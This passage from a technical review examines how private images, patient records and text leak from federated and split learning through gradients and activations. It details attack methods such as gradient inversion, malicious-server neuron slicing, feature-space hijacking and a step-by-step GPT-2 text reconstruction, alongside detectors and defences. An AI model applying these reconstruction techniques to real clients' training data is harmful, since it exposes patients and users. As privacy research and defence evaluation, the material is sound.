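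Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations using their average and spread. In training mode, a layer computes these from the client's current batch, so the gradient depends on the images in a more complicated way. In inference mode, it uses stored values. Valadi and colleagues could reconstruct images from a standard ResNet-18 when the client used inference mode, but not when it used training mode. They did succeed in training mode with a version of ResNet-18 that normalises before each convolution instead of after it.

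The stored averages can also help an attacker. By default, a client updates each one by combining 90% of the old value with 10% of the current batch's. If the server sent out an average of 2.0 and gets back 2.3, it can compute 10 × 2.3 − 9 × 2.0 = 5, the exact average for the client's batch. This information improved the reconstructions from the more vulnerable ResNet-18, though their similarity scores rose only from 0.030 to 0.054. Such scores were poor at distinguishing success from failure, so the researchers also judged the pictures by eye.

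### Generated pictures and altered models

Generative attacks narrow the search with a generator, a second network trained to produce realistic images. Guo and colleagues tested three kinds. One searches for the generator input whose image produces a gradient closest to the client's. It produced convincing images of the right kind of object, even when the researchers replaced the client's gradient with random noise, as long as they supplied the label. The images came from the generator's training, so they are not evidence that the update leaked data. Melis and colleagues had raised the same objection to reconstructed handwritten digits.

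The other two kinds of attack recovered the client's actual images, but under narrower conditions. One adjusts the generator's weights and worked only on models with the sigmoid activation function, which modern networks rarely use. The other trains a network to turn gradients directly into images, and the attacker needs data similar to the client's to train it. A phone company might not have such data, but a hospital that runs the server for a group of hospitals could.

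Attacks by a malicious server often sort the records before dividing the gradients. The server can insert a layer whose neurons all measure an image's brightness but have different cutoffs. One responds to every image brighter than 100, say, and the next to every image brighter than 110. Subtracting the second neuron's gradients from the first's leaves only the contribution of images between 100 and 110. If there is just one such image, division recovers it. With 1,000 such neurons, Guo and colleagues recovered 60 or 61 of the 64 images in a single batch on all three datasets they tried.

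They consider these attacks impractical because a client can inspect the model it receives and notice the extra layer. They advise clients to use complex networks, large batches and several local steps, and to check the model for changes. They also say that closed-form attacks, which calculate the input directly, require a malicious server. The 2026 subtraction attack does not require one for networks with the right first layer. Its server sends out an ordinary model, so a client could not detect the attack by inspecting the model.

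### Why recent studies reach opposite conclusions

In a 2025 paper, since revised, Valadi and colleagues conclude that an honest-but-curious server is unlikely to reconstruct images by optimisation from modern models in their usual configurations, even when the batch is a single image. In November 2026, Ren and Zhang still wrote that attacks had "convincingly demonstrated" that gradients leak private data.

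Researchers attacked five current image classifiers trained on ImageNet, using a batch of one photograph, supplying the correct label and tuning the attack extensively. They recovered a picture with some recognisable structure only from Swin-T, and when they added a second photograph to the batch, they got only noise from that model too. They also attacked three object detectors, which find and label the things in a scene, and recovered nothing when the detectors were in training mode.

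A failed search could mean that the update lacks the necessary information or that the search went wrong. To distinguish these, the researchers built a test that follows a straight path from random noise to the true image. At each point, it compares a step towards the true image with ten random steps of the same size. If a random step often reduces the mismatch more, the mismatch can't guide an attacker from noise to the true image. For the detectors in training mode, the best random step reduced the mismatch more than the step towards the true image 88 to 97% of the time.

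This is good evidence about the detectors, but the test did not work for the ImageNet classifiers. At that image size, the random steps were too weak to be a useful comparison, even for models that resisted the attack. The conclusion about those classifiers therefore rests on failed attacks against one photograph, which the researchers had chosen because it was vulnerable on Swin-T. A failed attack also does not prove that the image is absent from the update. Versions of two of the classifiers adapted to small images passed the path test but still resisted reconstruction.

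The studies differ mainly in the models and the method of attack:

| | Subtraction attack | Search attack |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | Fully connected, with ReLU | Convolution or image patches |
| Model | Two layers, random weights | Modern classifiers and detectors |
| Client's training | One step | One step |
| Method | Divide, then subtract | Adjust a guess until the gradients match |
| Result | 94.7% of 128 ImageNet photographs | Partial picture of one photograph, from one of five ImageNet classifiers |

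Both findings can be true, because the subtraction attack exploits a particular layer that the modern image models do not have. On a full-size photograph, a fully connected first layer with 1,000 neurons would need about 150 million weights, so designers of image models normally avoid it. On a patient table with 30 columns, the same layer needs only 30,000 weights and is a common choice. The 2026 result should therefore worry a hospital training a small network on patient records more than one training a modern scan classifier, even though the attack was demonstrated on ImageNet photographs.

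Some scan classifiers are not modern, however, and Valadi and colleagues warn that common medical-imaging models, which are often small and take low-resolution images, resemble the ones they found vulnerable. Their conclusion also doesn't cover attacks that use learned knowledge of what the images look like. One such attack they cite, GradViT, reconstructs full-size images from vision transformers with the help of another pretrained network.

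When clients fine-tune with LoRA, the server receives gradients only for the small added matrices. Guo and colleagues still recovered low-resolution images, including faces, from these gradients, but could not recover full-size photographs. Smaller pretrained models leaked less, perhaps because their added matrices are smaller.

### Tables and text

People can usually tell whether a reconstructed photograph is plausible, but a reconstructed record of a 67-year-old patient who stayed in hospital for three days can look plausible even if no such patient exists. An attacker who recovers a tenth of the records correctly can do much less with them without knowing which ones are correct. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *No More Guessing* that the difficulty of checking reconstructed records has made tabular data seem safer than it is.

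An earlier attack on tables repeated the search 10 to 30 times and counted as reliable the quarter of the columns on which the results agreed most. This took a lot of computation and still left gaps and errors. Diana and colleagues designed an attack in which a malicious server can prove when it has isolated one record. The server keeps the model's structure but gives several first-layer neurons the same weights and different biases, which divides the data into parallel slices. If the weights picked out only age, one slice might contain the patients between 60 and 70.

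An algebraic test shows whether a slice contains exactly one record. If it does, the server calculates the record's columns and then its target value, such as a person's income. If the slice contains more, the server sends out narrower slices in the next round. An earlier version of the method stopped once the slices reached a preset width, and could return a false record without warning if two people's records were close together.

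This attack assumes that the same client computes one gradient over the same full dataset in every round, so it would work against a hospital that takes part throughout but not against a phone that takes part once. The subtraction attack needs only one round and no altered weights, and its label test also identifies which recovered records are genuine. It recovered every HARUS record in a batch of 64, so it is hard to argue that tabular data is safe because nobody can check whether the recovered records are correct.

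When a model is trained on text, its updates first reveal which words the text contains, as in McMahan and colleagues' simple text model. A larger language model can have the same weakness if the client trains the embedding table, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, because the input produces non-zero gradients only in the rows for tokens in the client's text. The server can then identify the words but not their order. This method does not work directly if the client freezes the table, as in ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, or if the model also uses the table to predict the next token, since nearly every row then receives a gradient.

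Recovering whole sentences requires a further attack. Ren and Zhang cite work that extends gradient inversion to language models and finds that gradients may expose sensitive text. Diana and colleagues note that some exact attacks work only when there are fewer records than input values per record, so they suit images and text better than tables with few columns. The failure of attacks on modern image models is therefore weak evidence that text is safe, and Valadi and colleagues leave open whether their conclusions apply to other kinds of data.

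### The Swedish heart-failure pilot

Two Swedish healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, wanted to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. In 2022 they tried federated learning with AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, and asked IMY, the Swedish privacy authority, how data-protection law applied. According to Valadi and colleagues, IMY found that the local model weights might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose, and the project was not extended as a result.

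IMY's final report, *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023), raises the risk that the local weights "remember" patient data, but the attacker it considers is the other hospital, using the finished shared model. It examines two attacks: membership inference and model inversion, which works backwards from a model's predictions. Neither starts from a client's gradient. The hospitals used no real patient data in the trial, so IMY was assessing possible risks rather than an actual leak.

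For membership inference, one hospital would run its own patients' records and invented ones through the shared model, then train a second model to tell the two apart by the shared model's predictions. It could then test whether other likely records had been in the training data and rule out its own patients. For model inversion, it would start with a random record and change the values until the shared model predicted readmission with near certainty. IMY treats such a record as probably belonging to the training data. That inference is weak, because a good model should predict readmission for any sufficiently ill patient, including those not in the training data.

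The hospitals estimated that an attack would take specialist knowledge, intent and a couple of weeks' work, and might still fail. IMY's *English Summary* calls such an attack "possible, albeit cumbersome". IMY concluded that the hospitals would be disclosing personal data to each other. Each hospital appeared to have a legal basis for training on its own patients' data, but sharing was harder to justify because Swedish law generally makes patient data secret. IMY did not assess whether an exception applied. It said its conclusion did not cover every form of federated learning, and suggested considering simpler models, less overtraining and differential privacy.

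The pilot is therefore poor evidence about gradient inversion, though it shows that a regulator can find a disclosure on slight grounds. Hiding the individual updates from the server would not have changed the finding, because both hospitals would still have held the shared model. Modern image architectures would not have helped either, because the model worked on values such as age, sex and length of stay.

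Valadi and colleagues describe a later change in the Swedish position, citing a government inquiry's report, *En stärkt förmåga till modern datadelning* (Utredningen om integritetsfrämjande teknik i förvaltningen, 2026). The report holds that public bodies should make more use of privacy-enhancing technology, which it says includes federated learning. An IMY specialist was one of the inquiry's experts, but the conclusions are not IMY's own.

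In an April 2026 presentation, the authority also called such technology good to use (IMY, 2026). It said this in connection with a project on trusted execution environments, which are protected server hardware that isolates a program from the machine's operator. The Swedish government (Regeringen) has told parliament that the authority wants more public funding for research in the field. These statements support the technologies in general, but the 2023 objection still applies to any two hospitals that plan to exchange unprotected weights.

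## How much of the data can be recovered from activations and representations

In split learning and representation sharing, each record has its own list of numbers, so an attacker does not have to separate the records first, as they would in gradient inversion. How hard it is to reconstruct a record from its list depends mainly on what the attacker knows about the layers that produced the list. In this section, "gradient" on its own means the cut-layer gradient, not the gradient of the weights.

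### An observer who has the client's layers

In the two-pixel network, the client sent the activations 1 and 0.5. An observer who knows the client's four weights can write down two equations for the brightness values $a$ and $b$:

$$0.5a - 0.5b = 1, \qquad 0.1a + 0.2b = 0.5.$$

The only solution is $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, which is the client's picture. If the client had sent the picture (1, 3) instead, the first unit's sum would have been −1 and its output zero. The observer would then have only the equation $0.1a + 0.2b = 0.7$ and the fact that $a$ is no larger than $b$, so many pictures would fit. A real cut layer has thousands of outputs, so zeros are less likely to leave the picture undetermined. Where no direct solution exists, the attacker can run guesses through the client's layers and adjust them until the activations match. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025)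 describes attacks of this kind. They often penalize rough images, as gradient inversion also does.

Observers often have the layers, because many clients start from a published language model or use a public encoder. In *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, Politis and Pappas (2026) measured how much text such an observer can read. They split GPT-2, a small twelve-layer language model, after its sixth layer. The client fine-tuned the model on 128 short Wikipedia passages, and the attacker then tried to rebuild 256 others, each 32 tokens long. The attacker had 32 public passages to practise on and the published weights of the first six layers, but not the client's fine-tuned weights. It did not change any of the messages.

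The attack has four steps.

1. The attacker runs the practice passages through the public layers and fits a linear map from each activation back to the entry for its token in the model's embedding table.
2. For each position in the private text, the attacker applies this map to the activation and lists the 32 closest tokens.
3. An attacker who also sees the gradients replaces half of the list with tokens that they suggest. The model learns to predict the next token, so the gradient at one position carries a signal about the token after it.
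4. The attacker builds the text from left to right, runs the candidates through the public layers, and keeps the two partial texts whose activations best match those the client sent.

Politis and Pappas repeated the experiment with a cut after the third layer, and with an attacker who had the client's fine-tuned weights:

| Cut after layer | Attacker's weights | Tokens, activations only | Tokens, with gradients | Exact documents, activations only | Exact documents, with gradients |
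|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Public | 97.39% | 98.29% | 43.13% | 55.51% |
| 3 | Fine-tuned | 97.81% | 98.72% | 51.41% | 66.13% |
| 6 | Public | 94.20% | 97.38% | 13.71% | 37.77% |
| 6 | Fine-tuned | 94.81% | 98.27% | 20.23% | 58.55% |

In the main setting, with public weights and a cut after layer six, the gradients raise token recovery by 3.17 percentage points (95% interval 2.72 to 3.64) but nearly triple the share of documents that come out perfect. The two scores diverge because one wrong token spoils a document. The first token is a special case, since no earlier position predicts it and the gradients can't help. Both attackers got it wrong almost half the time, though in a third of those cases the only error was a leading space. Over the other 31 positions, the published counts imply an error rate of about 4.5% without the gradients and 1.2% with them. If errors fall independently,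 the chance of a perfect document is

$$0.53 \times 0.955^{31} \approx 0.13 \quad \text{without gradients}, \qquad 0.54 \times 0.988^{31} \approx 0.37 \quad \text{with them},$$

which is close to what the researchers measured. The document score therefore depends heavily on length. At the same error rates, only 1% or 2% of 300-token documents would come out perfect even with the gradients, although a reader could follow nearly all of them.

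Two controls confirm that the gain comes from the gradients. When the attacker received the gradients of a different document, token recovery fell to 93.91%, slightly lower than with no gradients. Adding noise as large as a typical gradient entry to what the attacker saw still left recovery at 96.83%.

The figure for activations alone matters more in practice because using a trained split model involves no gradients. An observer could still read about 94% of the tokens in every question the client asks. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and the passages were short and encyclopaedic, so other models and texts may leak more or less.

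### An observer who has only similar data

An attacker who doesn't have the client's layers can build a substitute for them. UnSplit, an early attack of this kind, guesses both the inputs and the layers, adjusting one and then the other until the outputs match the client's activations. The activations constrain these guesses very little, because many combinations of layers and inputs produce the same activations.

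Having data similar to the client's narrows the attacker's choice of substitutes for the client's part of the model. In *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024), the attacker trains a substitute whose outputs on public images resemble the client's activations, then trains a second network to turn those outputs back into images. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with one layer on the client, the attack, called FORA, produced reconstructions that scored 0.926 for similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. UnSplit scored 0.171, and PCAT, another attack that trains a substitute client, scored 0.853.

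*Guarding the Middle* (Zaland, Mistry and Bhuyan, 2026) assumes a server that knows the architecture of the client's layers and has images like the client's. The server runs its own images through those layers and trains a network to reconstruct the images from the outputs. The attack as written also uses the layers' weights, so the attacker knows more than the paper states. This attacker should therefore be grouped with the GPT-2 observer, and FORA is better evidence of what an attacker can recover with similar data alone.

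### A server that retrains the client's layers

A malicious server can use false gradients to train the client's layers for a purpose of its own. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020), in *Unleashing the Tiger*, call this feature-space hijacking. Their server does not know the client's architecture, its weights or even the task. It needs only unlabelled data of the same general kind, such as photographs of other people's faces, and it trains three networks:

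- an encoder, which turns public pictures into codes of the same length as the client's activations;
- a decoder, which turns those codes back into pictures;
- a discriminator, which tries to tell the client's activations from the encoder's codes.

The server trains the encoder and decoder together until the decoded pictures match the originals. At the same time it sends the client the gradient of

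$$L = \log\bigl(1 - D(f(x))\bigr),$$

where $f(x)$ is the client's activations for a private picture $x$, and $D$ is the probability the discriminator gives that they came from the server's own encoder. Each step that lowers this loss makes the activations look more like the codes. The client believes it is training a classifier. Once the discriminator can't tell the two apart, the server feeds the client's activations to its decoder and gets the private pictures.

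The attack took about 1,000 training steps to reconstruct handwritten digits accurately, and about 3,000 for faces. Clients rely on the server to tell them how well the model is doing, so the server can keep them training for as long as the attack needs. The public data did not have to match the client's data closely. With celebrity photographs as the public data, the attack reconstructed pictures from a much more varied collection, including infants and greyscale images, which the celebrity set lacked. When the researchers removed one digit from the public data, the server could still reconstruct that digit in the client's data, and the error was clearly larger only for zero.

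A server can infer a single attribute of each record by replacing the decoder with a classifier. Pasquini and colleagues did this to identify the people in photographs as men or women with over 90% accuracy, in fewer steps than a full reconstruction takes. Keeping the labels on the client does not prevent these attacks, because the server can replace the gradients from the client's last layers with its own.

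### Catching a server in the act

Clients can look for signs of hijacking in the gradients the server returns. In *SplitGuard* (2021), a client occasionally sends examples with deliberately wrong labels. An honest server returns unusual gradients for these examples, but a hijacking server doesn't use the labels, so its gradients look the same as usual.

*Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose*, by Fu, Ma and colleagues, presents SplitSpy, an attack that defeats this test. The server trains an honest classifier on the side, uses its errors to spot the mislabelled examples, and returns honest gradients only for those. *SplitGuard*'s scores for this server fell in the same range as for an honest one, and the stolen pictures were about as good as those from undetected hijacking. *SplitGuard* discusses the possibility that a server might change its behaviour after noticing the test, but calls this unlikely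 and expresses the hope that clients would notice the change.

Fu and colleagues then proposed a detector that doesn't plant anything in the training data. In honest training, gradients from two examples with the same label tend to point in more similar directions than gradients from examples with different labels. In hijacked training, the label makes no difference. The client combines the size of this gap, its steadiness and the overlap between the two groups into a score, and stops training if the score is too low. The detector caught ordinary hijacking, SplitSpy and four attacks designed to evade it. It starts checking at the 50th step, well before the roughly one thousand steps an attacker needs to reconstruct even simple images of digits.

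*SplitOut* (2023) reports almost perfect detection using a standard outlier-detection method to compare the server's gradients with those from honest training. This requires more computation on the client, which split learning is meant to reduce. The paper also warns that a server could train honestly for a while and attack later, a weakness the method shares with the earlier detectors.

A client can't detect an attacker who only watches. Khan and Michalas (2025), in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, note that passive attacks are harder to detect but give the attacker less control. The loss of control may matter little, because FORA, which sends no false gradients, produced almost the same reconstructions as hijacking. A good detector therefore pushes a dishonest server towards passive attacks, and the activations still need protection against those.

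### An observer who wants only the labels

When two companies split a model, the one with the customers' features can identify rare labels from the size of the gradients, but only if the labels are yes-or-no and very unbalanced. *Similarity-based Label Inference Attack against Training and Inference of Split Learning* instead groups records whose gradients or activations point the same way. Fu and colleagues use this same pattern to recognise an honest server, so training that passes their test also tends to expose the labels.

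Kariyappa and Qureshi's *ExPLoit* treats the labels as parameters to learn. The attacker saves the activations it sent and the gradients it received, then starts with random labels and a random stand-in for the other company's layers. It replays the training and adjusts both until the replay produces the saved gradients. Many wrong combinations could fit, so the attack adds three requirements. The classes must occur in the right proportions, each label must clearly favor one class, and the stand-in must predict the labels well. The attacker has to know how many classes there are and roughly how common each is.

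The attack recovered up to 99.53% of labels, and 94.38% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. It worked when the other company's part of the network had up to eight layers, whereas UnSplit's label inference works well only when that part has one layer. Liu and colleagues point out that an attack on a language model's labels is also an attack on the text.

Researchers disagree about whether adding noise to the gradients can stop attacks without making the model much less accurate. Kariyappa and Qureshi found that enough noise to stop their attack greatly reduced accuracy on several image datasets. Qiu, Leontiadis and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Privacy Leakage in Split Learning*, found that a little noise was enough and lowered the model's score by only 0.01, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

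Qiu and colleagues studied an arrangement for advertising and similar tasks in which the server runs the first layers and each client runs the last ones, using its own private features and label. The server knows the client's layers, so it can try every combination of features and label and keep the one whose gradient is closest to the gradient the client sent. This search took up to 16.8 seconds per record. Without noise, it recovered the labels and most features perfectly.

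Differences between the attacks probably explain much of the disagreement. Qiu and colleagues match each record separately, so a little noise can change which combination is closest. *ExPLoit* fits one stand-in to all the records at once, and noise partly averages out over thousands of them. Qiu and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 times the clipping limit, compared with 4 times the limit in Abadi and colleagues' example of private training. Such weak noise stopped one attack, but it shouldn't be expected to stop them all.

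### Whether a deeper cut is safer

In the GPT-2 results, activations became somewhat harder to read as the client ran more layers, as designers often assume. Moving the cut from the third layer to the sixth reduced token recovery from 97.39% to 94.20%, and the share of documents recovered exactly from 43.13% to 13.71%. But the gradients became more revealing. An attacker who used them without the activations recovered 24% of tokens at the third layer and 50% at the sixth. Pasquini and colleagues found that the depth of the cut mostly affected how long a hijacking attack took. The final reconstructions were about equally good at all four depths they tried.

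Passing text through more layers of a language model before sharing its internal states offers little protection. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, by Nikolaou and colleagues, proves that for almost all settings of the weights, different inputs give a transformer language model different internal states, so extra layers rearrange the information about the text but don't remove it. The paper's algorithm, SipIt, rebuilds a text one position at a time by running candidate tokens through the layers until the resulting state matches the observed one. Politis and Pappas ran their own version against GPT-2 with a limit of 128 steps per token. When the model was split after layer six, it recovered 95.2% of tokens using the public weights and 98.1% using the client's fine-tuned ones. The theorem doesn't mean that anyone can recover text from any split model, because the attacker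 needs access to the layers, and the step limit removes SipIt's guarantee of exact recovery.

A passage of text can be recovered from its embedding, the single list of numbers that represents it. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) demonstrates this on the kind of embeddings that search systems store. Its method, Vec2Text, guesses the text, computes the guess's embedding, and repeatedly corrects the guess using the difference from the stored embedding. It recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. An institution that uploads embeddings of clinical notes from a public encoder gives an attacker the same starting point, because the attacker has the embeddings and can run the encoder.

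A second GPT-2 experiment by Politis and Pappas seems at first to favour deeper cuts. The server trained six consecutive layers, and both parties rounded their messages to 8 bits. The attacker used only the linear map from the first attack. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and the last column compares it with a model that the client trained alone:

| First layer the server trains | Tokens recovered, above guessing | Perplexity |
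|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 points | 1.3 times as high |
| 1 | 92 points | 1.1 times as high |
| 2 | 69 points | 3 times as high |
| 3 | 2 points | 54 times as high |

Starting the rounding at layer 3 (the fourth layer, counting from zero) almost stopped the attack, but it also ruined the model. The attacker in that row reads the output of three layers, as in the earlier experiment, where the attacker recovered 97% of the tokens from unrounded activations. The rounding therefore provided the protection, by destroying information that the server also needed.

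### What theory rules out and what it can promise

Activations and uploaded representations are both instance encodings, which transform each record separately so that others can train on the results. Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, prove that no such scheme can remain useful and satisfy a strong definition of privacy, which requires that an attacker who proposes two datasets cannot tell which one the client encoded.

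A simple case shows the conflict between privacy and learning. Suppose two datasets contain the same photographs, but one labels cats 1 and dogs 0 while the other does the reverse. If the encodings are good for learning, anyone can train a model on them, show it a new cat and tell from its answer which dataset the client used. If nobody can tell, the model can't have learned the labels.

The theorem does not rule out the weaker goal of revealing the general pattern while hiding each photograph. Carlini and colleagues tested this goal on the image-blending scheme InstaHide and broke the scheme with a practical attack. Their result applies only to InstaHide, so whether another encoding hides individual records must be assessed separately.

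Fisher information offers a partial answer for clients that add random noise to their activations. It measures how strongly a noisy message depends on the input. Let $J$ be the table of slopes of each activation with respect to each of the $d$ input values, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise. The Fisher information is $J^\top J / \sigma^2$. By the Cramér–Rao inequality, a standard result in statistics, every unbiased attack has

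$$\text{average squared error per value} \;\ge\; \frac{d}{\operatorname{tr}(J^\top J)/\sigma^2}.$$

The slopes in the two-pixel network are the client's weights, 0.5, −0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, and their squares sum to 0.55. With noise of $\sigma = 0.5$, the bound is $2 / (0.55/0.25) \approx 0.91$. An attacker's typical error in brightness would therefore be at least $\sqrt{0.91} \approx 0.95$, in a picture whose true values are 3 and 1. Without noise the bound is zero, which agrees with the exact solution found earlier.

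"Unbiased" means the attacker's guesses average to the true input over repeated draws of the noise. *Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information* (2022) observes that most real attacks are biased, because they use prior knowledge such as the smoothness of photographs. These attacks can achieve a lower error than the bound. For example, an attacker who knows that a scan belongs to one of two patients needs only enough information to choose between them. A bound that covers such attackers must be based on assumptions about what they already know. Even then, a limit on squared error doesn't ensure that a face is unrecognisable or that a diagnosis stays hidden.

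### Defences without a formal guarantee

*NoPeek* (2020) trains the client's layers to discard whatever the task does not require. It adds a penalty for distance correlation, a measure of how strongly the activations depend on the raw input, so the client minimises

$$\alpha_1 \cdot \text{distance correlation}(x, f(x)) + \alpha_2 \cdot \text{task loss}.$$

A larger $\alpha_1$ favours privacy over accuracy. Pasquini and colleagues accept that the penalty offers reasonable protection against a passive observer, but found it ineffective against hijacking. The client controls the penalty, but the server controls the other term through the gradients it sends, and it can make those gradients larger.

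Zaland and colleagues add noise to the raw images and average the activations of a group of clients, so that the server's layers work on the mean. This raised the error of the reconstructions by up to 50% and lowered their similarity to the originals by up to 40%. They describe a server doing the averaging, so the unaveraged activations still reach a machine that the clients have to trust. All the clients in a group also have to predict their different labels from the same average, but the researchers report that accuracy holds up if the groups are a suitable size.

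Secret mixup blends each activation, at a weight of 0.75, with a decoy activation recycled from earlier training data. Politis and Pappas attacked GPT-2 under this defence and rebuilt at most 1.48% of documents exactly, but recovered 83% to 91% of tokens, which leaves between three and six errors in a 32-token passage. The defence hid names better than other details, reducing their recovery to between 48% and 66%, while the attack still found at least 94% of numbers. For a clinical note, that would leave most doses and test results readable. The defence also raised perplexity by 27% to 32%. The attacks took no account of the decoys, so an attack designed for them might recover more.

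A secret rotation of the activations protects only against observers who don't have the rotation and can't work it out. In experiments that Politis and Pappas re-examined, an eavesdropper on the network who lacked the rotation recovered only 3.71% of tokens overall, and 5.73% in the worst session. But the server must undo the rotation before running its layers, so anyone who breaks into the server sees the original activations. An eavesdropper who knows some of the text can also work out the rotation. In a model with 27 billion parameters, recovering half of the tokens took about 258 known pairs of tokens and activations when the model was cut at depth 1, 356 at depth 4 and 618 at depth 8, which is only 2.4 times as many as at depth 1.

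Gradients can reveal which rows are decoys, however realistic the decoys are. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys*, studied a U-shaped system whose client sent batches of 80 rows, 32 real and 48 decoys. The client computed the loss on the real rows only and sent the server the gradient for each row. Because the decoys had no effect on the loss, their gradients were exactly zero, and the server could pick out the real rows in all 4,096 batches of every run.

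Zeros in the gradients revealed which rows were real but not what they contained. A separate attack on the contents recovered only about one more token per hundred than guessing would. Clipping the gradients and adding noise to every row hid the zeros and raised perplexity by about 1%. The tests did not cover attacks that accumulate information over many training steps.

### How a faulty test makes a defence look sound

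The decoy system passed its original privacy test, but the testers attacked only the activations going to the server and didn't consider the gradients that followed them. Politis and Pappas repeated the test on settings that preserved the model's quality. Every run passed when the attacker had only the activations and failed once the attacker also had the gradients.

Their later review of split language models describes a different error, in which the testers compared each token's activation with the next token instead of the current one. With the text "the patient has diabetes", an attacker who correctly read "has" would have been marked wrong for not answering "diabetes". The test measured how well the activations predicted the next word, so its low scores were not evidence that the current word was safe.

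An attack can also fail because it is too weak to find anything. Testers can check for this by running the attack on an unprotected model, or on one with a deliberately planted leak. In the decoy study, a planted leak at 10% coverage raised the attacker's token score by 4.19 points over guessing, but cross-entropy moved only from 1.114 to 1.115, so testers who relied on cross-entropy would have missed the leak. In the same study, one decoder identified up to 28.5% of tokens from unprotected activations, where guessing would get 4.4%, but did no better than guessing on protected ones. This is fair evidence that the defence stopped that decoder.

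A study of 19 split configurations required 24 attacks, but only four passed such a check. Those four exposed 13 of the configurations. The other six configurations failed because they harmed the model or because the server's layers added too little. Weak attacks can thus prove that a system leaks, but not that it is safe. The next experiments used better attacks to test seven redesigned defences based on rounding and noise. All seven leaked well above the permitted level, and the two with the coarsest rounding also damaged the model too much for it to be usable.

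Mutual information measures how much a message reveals about the input. The usual neural estimator gives only a lower bound, so an estimate near zero is compatible with any amount of leakage. In an example from Politis and Pappas, a client sends its data in plain form, one of 256 possible symbols at a time. Each message reveals 8 bits, but an estimator whose network always outputs zero gives an estimate of zero.

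All these cases come from a single research programme, and two of its own researchers re-examined them already knowing the results. The cases show how such tests go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

### Comparing activations with model updates

To rank the two kinds of message, researchers would have to train the same model on the same data both ways and attack each message with equally strong methods. Akter, Hossain and colleagues (2026) come close in *Hybrid Federated and Split Learning for Privacy Preserving Clinical Prediction*. They trained federated, split and hybrid models on three public health datasets to predict deaths in intensive care (eICU), hospital admissions (MEPS) and controlled cholesterol (NHANES). The hybrid works like SplitFed, except that a single server both trains on the activations and averages the client layers.

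Their privacy test asks whether a simple classifier can tell, from the activations, which records were in the training data. In the table, 0.5 means guessing in both the prediction and the membership columns:

| Dataset | Prediction: federated / split / hybrid | Membership test: split / hybrid | Traffic in MB: federated / split / hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | 0.48 / 0.51 / 0.49 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 2.0 / 3.6 / 3.8 |
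| MEPS | 0.66 / 0.62 / 0.75 | 0.51 / 0.49 | 0.9 / 32.2 / 80.8 |
| NHANES | 0.77 / 0.75 / 0.76 | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.8 / 33.2 / 33.3 |

The membership test has no federated column because the researchers ran it only on activations. Their results therefore can't show which message reveals more.

These results are also weak evidence that the activations are safe. The attacker was a logistic regression on 32 numbers, and the paper reports no check that this attack could detect a leak. On eICU, none of the three models predicted better than guessing, so they had probably memorised little. The attack was already at chance before the researchers added clipping and noise, so the results don't support the paper's conclusion that these defences can reduce the leakage. With the defences, the eICU score fell from 0.48 to 0.42, which is no improvement, because an attacker who is wrong more than half the time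 can reverse the answers. The other two scores rose slightly.

Membership inference is a poor measure of what activations reveal. *P3SL* (2025) also reports membership inference no better than chance on split models trained with a standard penalty against overfitting. But a server that has the client's layers can check whether a certain patient is in the data without a statistical attack, by computing the activations for that patient's record and looking for them among those it received. And the GPT-2 attacker recovered 94% of the tokens in passages that were never in the training data.

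No study seems to rank the two messages under equal conditions. Separate results can't be used to rank them, since they cover different data and attackers with different knowledge. The hybrid can be compared with split learning without an experiment, however. Politis and Pappas state the general rule that an observer who sees everything another sees, and more, can always do at least as well, because it can ignore the extra. The hybrid's server receives the client layers as well as the activations, so given the same activations it can learn at least as much as the server in split learning.

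## What differential privacy costs in each design

Differential privacy requires adding noise, and the same noise degrades the model more in some designs than in others. A federated server needs only the sum of the cohort's model updates, so noise added once to that sum can protect everyone in the cohort. In split learning and representation sharing, the server receives each record's numbers separately, so each record needs its own noise.

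### One dose of noise, or one for every record

Daly and colleagues describe an English keyboard model that Google trained with cohorts of 6,500 phones and a noise multiplier of 7.38. The multiplier is the standard deviation of the noise on each entry of the sum, divided by the clipping limit. Suppose each phone clips its model update to length 1. The server divides the noisy sum by 6,500, so the noise on each entry of the average is 7.38/6,500, or about 0.0011. Now suppose a split-learning client adds noise with the same multiplier to one image's activations, a list of 768 numbers that it has also clipped to length 1. It has no other records to share the noise with. The total length of the noise in the two cases, with 10 million parameters in the federated model, is

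$$\frac{7.38}{6{,}500}\sqrt{10{,}000{,}000} \approx 3.6, \qquad 7.38\sqrt{768} \approx 205.$$

The average update has a length of at most 1, so the noise is larger than the signal even in the federated case. Training still works because the noise points in a new random direction each time, while the updates keep moving the weights in useful directions. The noise added to the activations is 205 times their length.

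This comparison is rough because the federated noise has to cover every round in which a phone takes part and hides the phone's whole contribution, while the 205 covers one pass of one image and hides only that image. Noise on activations also partly averages out over training. If the server averaged 6,500 noisy activation vectors, the noise on each entry would fall to $7.38/\sqrt{6{,}500}$, or about 0.09. That is still 81 times the federated figure, and the server's layers have to process each noisy vector separately before any averaging can help.

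### Clipping and adding noise to model updates

*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google built the guarantee for Gboard, its Android keyboard. Each phone clips its whole model update and the server adds noise to the total, as in McMahan and colleagues' earlier method.

To help choose the clipping limit, each phone can report whether its update was shorter than the current limit. The server uses a noisy count of these reports to move the limit towards the median update length. For British English, the limit settled at about 5. A German model made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds with a limit that kept adjusting, so Google mostly uses this method to find a good value and then holds the limit there.

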